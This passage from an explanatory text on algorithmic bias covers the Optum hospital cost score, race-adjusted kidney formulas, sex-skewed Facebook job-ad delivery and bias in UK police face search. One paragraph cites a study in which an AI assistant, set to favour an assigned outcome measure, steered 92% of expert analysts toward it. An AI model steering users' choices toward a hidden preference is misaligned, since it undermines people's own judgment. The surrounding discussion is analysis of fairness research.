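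The goal of saving money is a weaker reason to predict total cost than it seems, because the programmes don't reduce all costs. They work mainly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wanted to save money should therefore have predicted avoidable cost. In the experiment, the patients selected by predicting avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of it, against 18.7% for those selected by predicting total cost, and more of them were Black. Even the patients selected by predicting chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by predicting total cost.

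UnitedHealth defended the product partly on the ground that it worked as designed. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the company as welcoming the researchers' confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The company added that hospitals should also consider other things, above all the doctor's expertise. But doctors at the hospital in the study had been free to use their expertise, and the programme's racial make-up hardly changed. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

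Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in an interview with Fierce Healthcare whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it, and pointed out that the study covered one medical centre. The manufacturer repeated the analysis and found the same gap in illness nationwide, so the gap wasn't limited to that centre. This doesn't show how other hospitals used the score, and a hospital that combined it with good clinical information might have made better choices.

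Whether the score broke the law is also in dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as lawful but not right, and claims that it broke no regulator's rule. But in a letter of October 25, 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments called the results unlawful in the state, whether or not anyone had intended them. Government Technology reports that they told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The letter was a demand, not a court judgment, so it doesn't settle the question.

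Obermeyer told reporters that the problem was the whole industry's approach, not one company. The finding led at least one other seller of risk scores, Milliman, to test its own models for racial bias, using the study's definition (Milliman, 2020).

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

The hospital score's error is what *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls label bias, a mismatch between the outcome that developers record and the one they care about. Checking predictions against the recorded outcome doesn't reveal this mismatch, as Barocas warned about tainted training data. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the score against a better outcome, the number of chronic conditions. They used artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had generated from the real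 ones and released, and converted each patient's score into a predicted number of conditions.

The converted score looked accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient when the records contained 1.36. Modenesi and colleagues then grouped patients with similar medical histories. A third of the records fell in a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and for this group the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient. It predicted too many for the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

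Black patients fared worse for two reasons. The group with high blood pressure, where the score was too low for both races, contained 49% of Black patients' records but only 33% of White patients'. Within that group, the score also understated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting the error for very sick patients in general would help with the first problem but could leave the second. Predicting illness directly greatly reduced both. A model that Modenesi and colleagues trained to do this had an overall racial gap of 0.13 conditions, compared with 0.65 for the converted score.

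A check for race alone could also have missed a disparity between women and men. When Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model on cost, it overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The records are artificial, so these numbers may not hold for the hospital's actual patients. Modenesi and colleagues stress that their audit worked only because the data included a better outcome measure than cost.

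Another method compares possible labels before a model is deployed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, introduces AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model can learn about each group. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. When the researchers selected patients by predicted chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison would have favoured illness as the better label in advance, but only if someone had included it among the candidates.

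*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than an impermissible one, such as race. The analyst recalibrates the score separately into a probability of each outcome, measures each person's prediction error for both, and tests whether the errors are larger for the impermissible outcome. If they are, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

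Coston tried this on a model that used test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, race was predicted better than first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam. A version that Coston trained to hide information about race also failed.

The 91% is less striking than it seems, because 93% of the students were white. If the scores had been random numbers, recalibration would have given every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. Coston measures error by the log loss, which is −ln p when the model gave probability p to what happened. For every white student, the loss would be −ln 0.93 = 0.07 for race and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for grades. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93% of students,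 even though the score contained no information about either.

Coston also reports a measure that doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. The model scores a random white student higher than a random non-white student 89% of the time, but it scores a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one without only 63% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the model tracks race more closely than it tracks first-year success.

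Passing the test would not show that the acceptable outcome was a good choice. A model of reoffending could pass because it predicts arrests well, although arrests are a doubtful measure of crime. At the hospital, checking whether the score predicted race would have revealed very little, since the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. To find the problem, an analyst would have had to suspect that cost was a poor measure of illness and have health records to compare it with.

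Analysts increasingly use language models to help build predictive models, which can include choosing the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for a different mistake about the target. They asked the models to write prediction code, in one case for a version of the artificial hospital records. A hospital deciding whom to enrol needs to know what patients would cost without the programme, but the records of enrolled patients show what they cost with it. If the programme keeps people healthy, a model trained on these records will underestimate the needs of similar patients. One remedy is to train the model only on people who did not enrol.

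Without a hint, none of the six older language models' 180 answers about the hospital accounted for the effect of enrolment on costs, and only 3 of the five newer models' 150 did. In another 60 of those 150, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't correct for it. The newer models accounted for the effect 99% of the time once the request described it in plain language. The damage at this hospital would probably have been small, since only about 0.9% of the patients in the records had enrolled. Zhang and Coston also took cost as the outcome, so their study doesn't show whether a language model would have chosen illness instead. They cite an Anthropic study that suggests such choices matter, in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly assigned the analysts' AI assistant to favour.

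### A kidney formula that included race

A formula for kidney function also harmed Black patients, but it did so by including race, which the hospital score left out. Doctors measure kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For decades, the standard American formulas also raised the estimate if the patient was Black. The 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159.

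This factor could delay a transplant. Patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their GFR falls to about 20, even if they are not yet on dialysis. If the formula gave 18 before the adjustment for race, a non-Black patient would qualify, but a Black patient's result would be 20.9 (18 × 1.159). The Black patient would have to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.3.

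The argument for including the race factor was that it made estimates of kidney function more accurate. In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. A formula that leaves out race and is fitted to everyone therefore tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients, which can lead to a mistaken diagnosis of kidney disease or too low a dose of a drug.

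Including race can also help the disadvantaged group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a 2024 study, examined predictions of disease risk for which Black patients' family histories were less completely recorded. Predictions made without race underestimated Black patients' risk, and including race made them better calibrated. It also raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. A higher predicted risk could bring patients more screening, whereas a higher estimate of kidney function gave them a later place in the queue.

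The accuracy argument supports the race factor only as an average over groups. Race is a social category, and nothing in a blood sample shows whether a particular patient differs from other people in the way the average Black participant did. Yet the formula produced two results for the same blood sample, depending on the race listed in the patient's record. Refitting the formula without race was also possible, with some loss of accuracy for each group.

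According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, two professional bodies of American kidney specialists set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a formula for estimating kidney function without race. The new formula appeared in 2021. In June 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, prohibited formulas that included race. The ban did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a second policy, in force since January 5, 2023, that lets them recover it. Transplant centres had to review their lists and apply for corrections.

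By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's summary of a study in JAMA Internal Medicine. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the rate then levelled off, and that the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Nobody assigned the corrections at random, so something else could have contributed to the rise. A general increase in transplants is a less likely explanation, because the rate for other patients did not rise similarly.

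*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one, and 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove when they would have qualified. Patients without a correction were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis on file. A person who had rarely seen a doctor before their kidneys failed would probably not have had the older results.

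## Job advertisements shown mostly to one sex

The hospital score harmed Black patients because its developer chose the wrong thing to predict. An advertising platform can predict what an employer wants, which is clicks on its job advertisement, and still show the advertisement mostly to men. This can happen even if the employer asked for both sexes and women are more likely to click, because it often costs more to show advertisements to women.

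### How a platform chooses who sees an advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook supplies text and a picture, defines an audience (such as all adults in the United States), sets a budget and picks an objective. The objective can be reach (as many viewers as possible), clicks, or "conversions" such as completed job applications. The advertiser can set a maximum price per result or let Facebook do the bidding.

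Whenever someone in the audience opens a page with room for an advertisement, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook's explanation that the winner is the advertisement with the highest "total value". This combines the bid with estimates of how likely people are to act on the advertisement and how relevant it is to this user, so the highest bid doesn't always win. Within the audience, Facebook therefore favours the people it expects to produce the result the advertiser is paying for.

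Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open one page, and an employer bids 50 cents per click. The platform correctly predicts that men will click 2% of the time and women 2.4%, so a view is worth 1 cent to the employer for a man and 1.2 cents for a woman. The rival bidders are mostly shops, which pay more for women. Their best offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.25 cents for a man, and between 0 and 2.4 cents for a woman. The employer therefore wins 80% of the auctions for men (1 ÷ 1.25) and 50% for women (1.2 ÷ 2.4), and pays the best rival offer each time it wins.

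| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the advertisement | 800 | 500 |
| Clicks | 16 | 12 |
| Total cost | $4 | $3 |
| Cost per click | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Men make up 62% of the people reached, although women are more likely to click and nobody asked for more men. If the specification is to get the most clicks for the money, the platform has met it, because 28 clicks is the most that $7 can buy in these auctions.

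The employer could reach men and women equally for the same $7 by bidding 39 cents per click for men and 62 cents for women. It would reach about 620 of each and get 27 clicks, but it would have to set its bids by sex. It could instead raise its single bid to 80 cents, which would reach every man and 80% of the women. The male share of those reached would fall to 56%, but the campaign would cost about twice as much.

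### A science-careers advertisement in 191 countries

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a real campaign of this kind with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They placed the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries and made all adults eligible to see it. They first bid at most 20 cents per click, then raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen it.

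Men saw the advertisement about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times, so men accounted for 56% of the views. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more times than women. Yet women were more likely to click on it, doing so in 0.167% of views compared with 0.131% for men.

A shortage of women on Facebook can't easily explain the gap, since women used the site more than men, according to industry surveys. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap was larger in countries where women had less schooling or fewer jobs, and found no sign that it was. But this check was weak, because the World Bank's index of equality between the sexes covered only 42 of the countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker treated the rest as if they had not scored above the median.

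Their preferred explanation is that advertising to women costs more. The bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged 45 cents, and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. For people aged 25 to 34, the difference was about 13 cents, though this estimate is imprecise. Records from a separate online retailer show that women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy something, which may explain why shops would pay more to reach women.

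The campaign paid almost exactly 12 cents per click for both sexes. This is still consistent with the explanation, because the cost per click is also equal in the invented auction above, where the employer loses more of the auctions for women. An advertiser that sees only what it paid would not notice the difference in price.

The click rates don't prove that women in general were as interested in the advertisement as men. Facebook chose which women saw it, and if women cost more to reach, the campaign would have won mainly the auctions for women whom Facebook predicted were especially likely to click. Those women could click more often than the men who saw it even if women in general were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the algorithm or the rival bids, and they call their evidence on the role of other advertisers suggestive.

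The researchers repeated the campaign in the United States on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter, and men got more of the views on all three. Instagram gave women only 14% of the views. It was the only platform where women appeared to click less than men, but that comparison is based on about four clicks by women.

An obvious remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the advertisement because federal employment discrimination law bars employers from aiming a job advertisement at one sex. A rule meant to keep employers from excluding women thus prevented an advertiser from reaching more of them. Lambrecht and Tucker also doubt that publishing the algorithm would have helped, since readers would have found only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

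### The same audience and budget, with different content

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running identical advertisements on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people reached fell from over 55% with the lowest budgets to under 45% with the highest. Only the budget varied, so the experiment provides better evidence than suggested bids do that low-budget campaigns lose the auctions to show advertisements to women.

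The researchers then kept the target audience and budget the same and varied the content. They ran the advertisements at the same time, so they all faced the same competition for the same people. Different prices for men and women therefore could not by themselves explain why one advertisement reached more men than another. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female, with most of the difference due to the picture.

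Users might have caused this by reacting differently to the pictures. To test this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the picture. When the target audience was all adult American users, invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects went to groups that were about 60% male, and those of stereotypically female subjects went to groups that were about 45% male. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would want them.

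Ali and colleagues also advertised jobs in 11 occupations, with five different pictures for each, and asked Facebook to maximize clicks. Their advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They then inferred race from where the views occurred.

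These results apply to the researchers' own advertisements, and Facebook might have shown another employer's picture of a lumberjack to a different audience. The experiment isolates the effect of an advertisement's content on who sees it, but it can't show whether that effect reflects a stereotype or a relevant difference between the people in the audience. If more men than women in North Carolina had experience of lumber work, Facebook could say that it had found the qualified candidates.

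### Jobs with the same requirements

American law lets employers prefer people who meet the genuine requirements of a job, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to answer that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of real jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different proportions of men and women in their existing workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If a platform considered only qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should have reached the same proportion of women.

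The researchers tested each pair of job ads on three audiences, which gave nine comparisons on each platform. On Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women on its staff reached a significantly larger share of women in all nine. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine differences was statistically significant, and only barely.

The LinkedIn result is weaker than the contrast suggests. The researchers had to infer each viewer's sex from the county, and for the audience whose counts they published, LinkedIn withheld the county for 31 to 44% of the views. Among the 900 views with a known county, women accounted for 49% of those for the Domino's advertisement and 54% of those for Instacart. This 5-point gap could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a real gap of up to about 12 points.

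Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's objective caused the difference. They had first chosen conversions as the objective, which encourages the platform to look for likely applicants. When they chose reach instead on Facebook, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. An employer that chooses conversions may therefore worsen the imbalance, but Facebook's own choices produced much of it.

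The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may have been more likely to click on Instacart's advertisement than on Domino's. Facebook's own defence is similar. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation that investigated the company's job advertisements, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the system tries to “serve people ads they will be most interested in”.

That defence seems adequate for cosmetics but weaker for jobs, because a prediction that is accurate for most women can still hide a vacancy from a woman who would have applied. She also can't discover the mistake. Ali and colleagues point out that a newspaper reader can pick up a paper aimed at somebody else, whereas Facebook users can't see the advertisements the platform doesn't show them.

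### The American settlement

Regulators and campaigners had at first focused on the audiences that advertisers chose. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people with certain "ethnic affinities" from seeing housing advertisements. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from selecting people by age, sex or postcode for housing, job and credit advertisements. Ali and colleagues note that this restriction does not change how the platform delivers advertisements within the chosen audience. It can even increase the influence of delivery, because a broader audience gives the platform more people to choose among.

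In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over how it delivered housing advertisements and the options it gave advertisers for choosing an audience. The government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. The two sides settled at once. According to Reuters (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the housing law allowed.

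The fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the settlement also required it to change how it delivered housing advertisements. Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Variance here means the difference between the people who were eligible to see an advertisement and the people who saw it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 41% of the views, the variance for sex is 9%. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on the share of advertisements that had to stay below certain limits, and a consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024, for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views:

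| Variance | Required share of advertisements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its targets for the wider group of advertisements with at least 300 views. These results suggest that a platform can deliver advertisements far more evenly than Facebook did in the lumber experiment. But the 10% limit is fairly loose. If half the people eligible for Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign were women, its variance was about 6%, which is within the limit. About one in seven of the larger housing advertisements still exceeded 10% for race. Meta doesn't record its users' race, so the race figures depend on estimates from surnames and neighbourhoods.

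The settlement and Guidehouse's checks covered only housing. According to Dotto's 2025 CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta also modified its American algorithm for job and credit advertisements. Guidehouse's figures don't show how well that worked.

The agreement called for court oversight through June 27, 2026. Less than three weeks before that date, the government's lawyers issued the memo on disparate impact that Kim and Eisler describe. Another federal case based on unequal effects therefore looks unlikely under the current administration.

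### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show advertisements for real jobs in six countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in the combined results, men received 90.9% of the views for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of the views for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

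Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took these findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users on the basis of sex.

Global Witness had not tried to separate the effects of price, qualifications and interest, as the academic researchers had, but the Institute still found its figures sufficient to establish a presumption of discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, Meta then had to rebut that presumption and did not. Meta had acknowledged that a user's sex could be one of the algorithm's inputs. The Institute held that the company had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. Giving Meta these responsibilities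 seems sensible, because it can examine its own predictions and auctions, while outsiders have to buy advertisements and infer the causes from the results.

Meta declined to comment to CNN on the ruling. In 2023 it responded to the findings by saying that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job advertisements by sex. That response didn't address the findings, because Global Witness hadn't targeted either sex and the imbalance arose in how the advertisements were delivered. Dotto notes that the Dutch ruling isn't legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further.

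France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). Meta had three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*), but it rejected the decision on November 4 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

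In an interview published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı on October 16, 2026, campaigner Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said the Dutch ruling had confirmed that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job advertisements. Bannor also discussed the risks on other companies' platforms.

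## Police face search: training data, model compression and the match threshold

British police had more control over their face-search software than employers advertising on Facebook, who couldn't change how the platform chose who saw their ads. The police software wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people. In 2024 the police reduced this difference by raising the match threshold, but they reversed the change the next month because searches were producing fewer leads.

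Police use the software for retrospective face recognition, which means identifying people in existing pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. It compares a picture with about 19 million custody photographs that forces across the United Kingdom share through the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for wanted people, uses separate systems.

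### From a face to a list of candidates

Modern face-search programs use a neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network turns each photograph into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train it on many photographs of known people, adjusting the weights until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

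The program then calculates a similarity score for two vectors. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. In a search, the program scores the submitted picture, called the probe, against every photograph in the database. It discards the photographs that score below a threshold and ranks the rest in a candidate list for an officer to examine.

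The program can fail to find someone who is in the database, or suggest a match for someone who isn't. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures both. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return a match.

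A single threshold can produce very different false positive rates if strangers in one group tend to look more alike to the network. Suppose that scores between different people average 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. At a threshold of 0.70, two strangers match with probability 0.003% in group A and 0.023% in group B. If p is this probability, a search against N strangers returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 1,000 strangers from the same group as the probe, the results are:

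| Threshold | Group A: searches with a false match | Group B: searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.1% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Raising the threshold cuts the gap between the groups from about 18 percentage points to 3, but it raises the ratio from about 7 to 9. The higher threshold protects people in both groups, but whether it is fairer depends partly on whether one compares the gap or the ratio. Using thresholds of 0.70 for group A and 0.75 for group B would equalise the rates. But the police would then have to sort people by race and treat their scores differently, which could lead to a charge of direct discrimination.

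### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, tested the police software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The software was version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The laboratory placed photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

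With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. If the specification had required only this, testing would have found almost nothing wrong for any group. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds and also searched for people who weren't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found, everyone | False positives, Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
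|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had a false positive rate almost 100 times that of white women. This ratio is very imprecise, because the rate for white women was 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The rate for Black women was also uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, because the test included only 60 of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduced the ratio to about 5 but widened the gap between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57. At 0.80, the false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties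 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

At the strictest setting, 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it missed some racial groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but it could harm the family of a missing person whom the police are trying to identify.

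The police and the Home Office have refused to disclose the threshold they use. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, and at those thresholds the differences in false positives were large.

The laboratory's rates probably don't apply directly to police searches. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, so every probe has more chances to resemble a stranger. It also has a different mix of people. If its mix matched that of recent arrests among these six groups, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and about 13 million of white men, over 400 times as many. White men's false positive rate could therefore rise more than Black women's. Police pictures are also often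 blurred, and the laboratory notes that image quality can change the scores.

A false match puts people in the database at risk, because an innocent person can become a suspect by resembling the person in the probe. The laboratory estimated who would appear at the top of false candidate lists if the demographic mix of probes matched that of recent arrests, keeping its balanced database and a threshold of 0.70. Black women's share fell to 9%, from 37% when each group had the same number of probes. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the shares, but Black women were still heavily overrepresented, since they made up only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of the false top candidates.

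### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic had become much less useful, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

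According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". It is hard to tell whether the police lost many real leads. In the laboratory, the algorithm found 91.9% of the people who were in the database even at a threshold of 0.90. If it did as well at the police's higher threshold, at most about 15% of their searches (14% ÷ 0.919) were for somebody in the database. At least 41 of every 56 candidate lists at the lower threshold would then have contained only the wrong people.

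The police can reasonably reply that a grainy picture from a security camera can score poorly even against the right person, so the higher threshold may have removed many more correct matches than it did in laboratory tests with good photographs. To find out, they would need to count how many of the possible matches at each threshold turned out to be correct, because a fall in the number of leads doesn't show how many correct matches were lost.

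Choosing a match threshold resembles the choice that Kraemer and colleagues described for heart scans, where the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. But a doctor weighs both mistakes for the same patient. The police gain from extra leads, while false leads harm people who had no part in the decision, and harm some groups more than others. Pete Fussey, a researcher who has reviewed police face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

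Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, and the Home Office published the test on December 4, 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had heard about the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, since the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men. The same tests found that a 2021 upgrade had increased correct matches sevenfold, which helps explain why police valued the software.

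### The official defence and the events of 2026

The Home Office said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence was that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer rechecks the match, and the police must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office and the police also reissued guidance, bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

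In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in a town he had never visited. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that he spent ten hours in a cell. When an interviewing officer finally showed him the suspect's picture, the officers laughed at how little he resembled it. His photograph was on the database because police had kept it after mistakenly arresting him in 2021 and releasing him without charge.

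Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling, saying officers had made their own assessment of the images. One arrest can't prove that bias caused the match, since white men also get false matches. But it shows that the human check can fail even when the faces are plainly different. Wilding also reports that South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested. Somebody had chosen him even though he was 32nd on a list of possible matches.

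The inspectorate's report of November 2026 suggests that such failures have causes beyond individual carelessness. Some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others searched with blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

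Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), software vendor CaraComp's summary of the inspection. The figure in the police chiefs' documents was 56%. The two figures may count different things, but the police clearly hadn't gone back to a setting that returned matches for only 14% of searches.

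On November 4, 2026, the government promised a specific law on police face recognition, independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The replacement algorithm, once due in 2026, will be available to forces from 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls it "without bias". The department had earlier said, more carefully, that the new algorithm *can* be used at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old one could too, at least for false positives, since the differences at 0.85 were not statistically significant in the laboratory's tests. The new algorithm may well tell faces apart better, but its results will still depend on the threshold the police choose.

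### *Gender Shades* and the American tests

The police software's unequal scores may come from unrepresentative training data, a common explanation for bias in face recognition. A network trained on few photos of Black women has few examples from which to learn the differences between their faces, so it may give different Black women similar vectors. But the laboratory tested only the finished product and did not investigate the cause.

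Concern about these differences grew after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* in 2018. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, which is a simpler task than identification. Their test set contained photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

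Common test collections could easily have hidden this. In one of them, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A program that failed on 34.7% of them would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, so its developers could still report an excellent result.

All three companies soon released new versions. In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so we can't tell from its results how much of the problem lay in the data.

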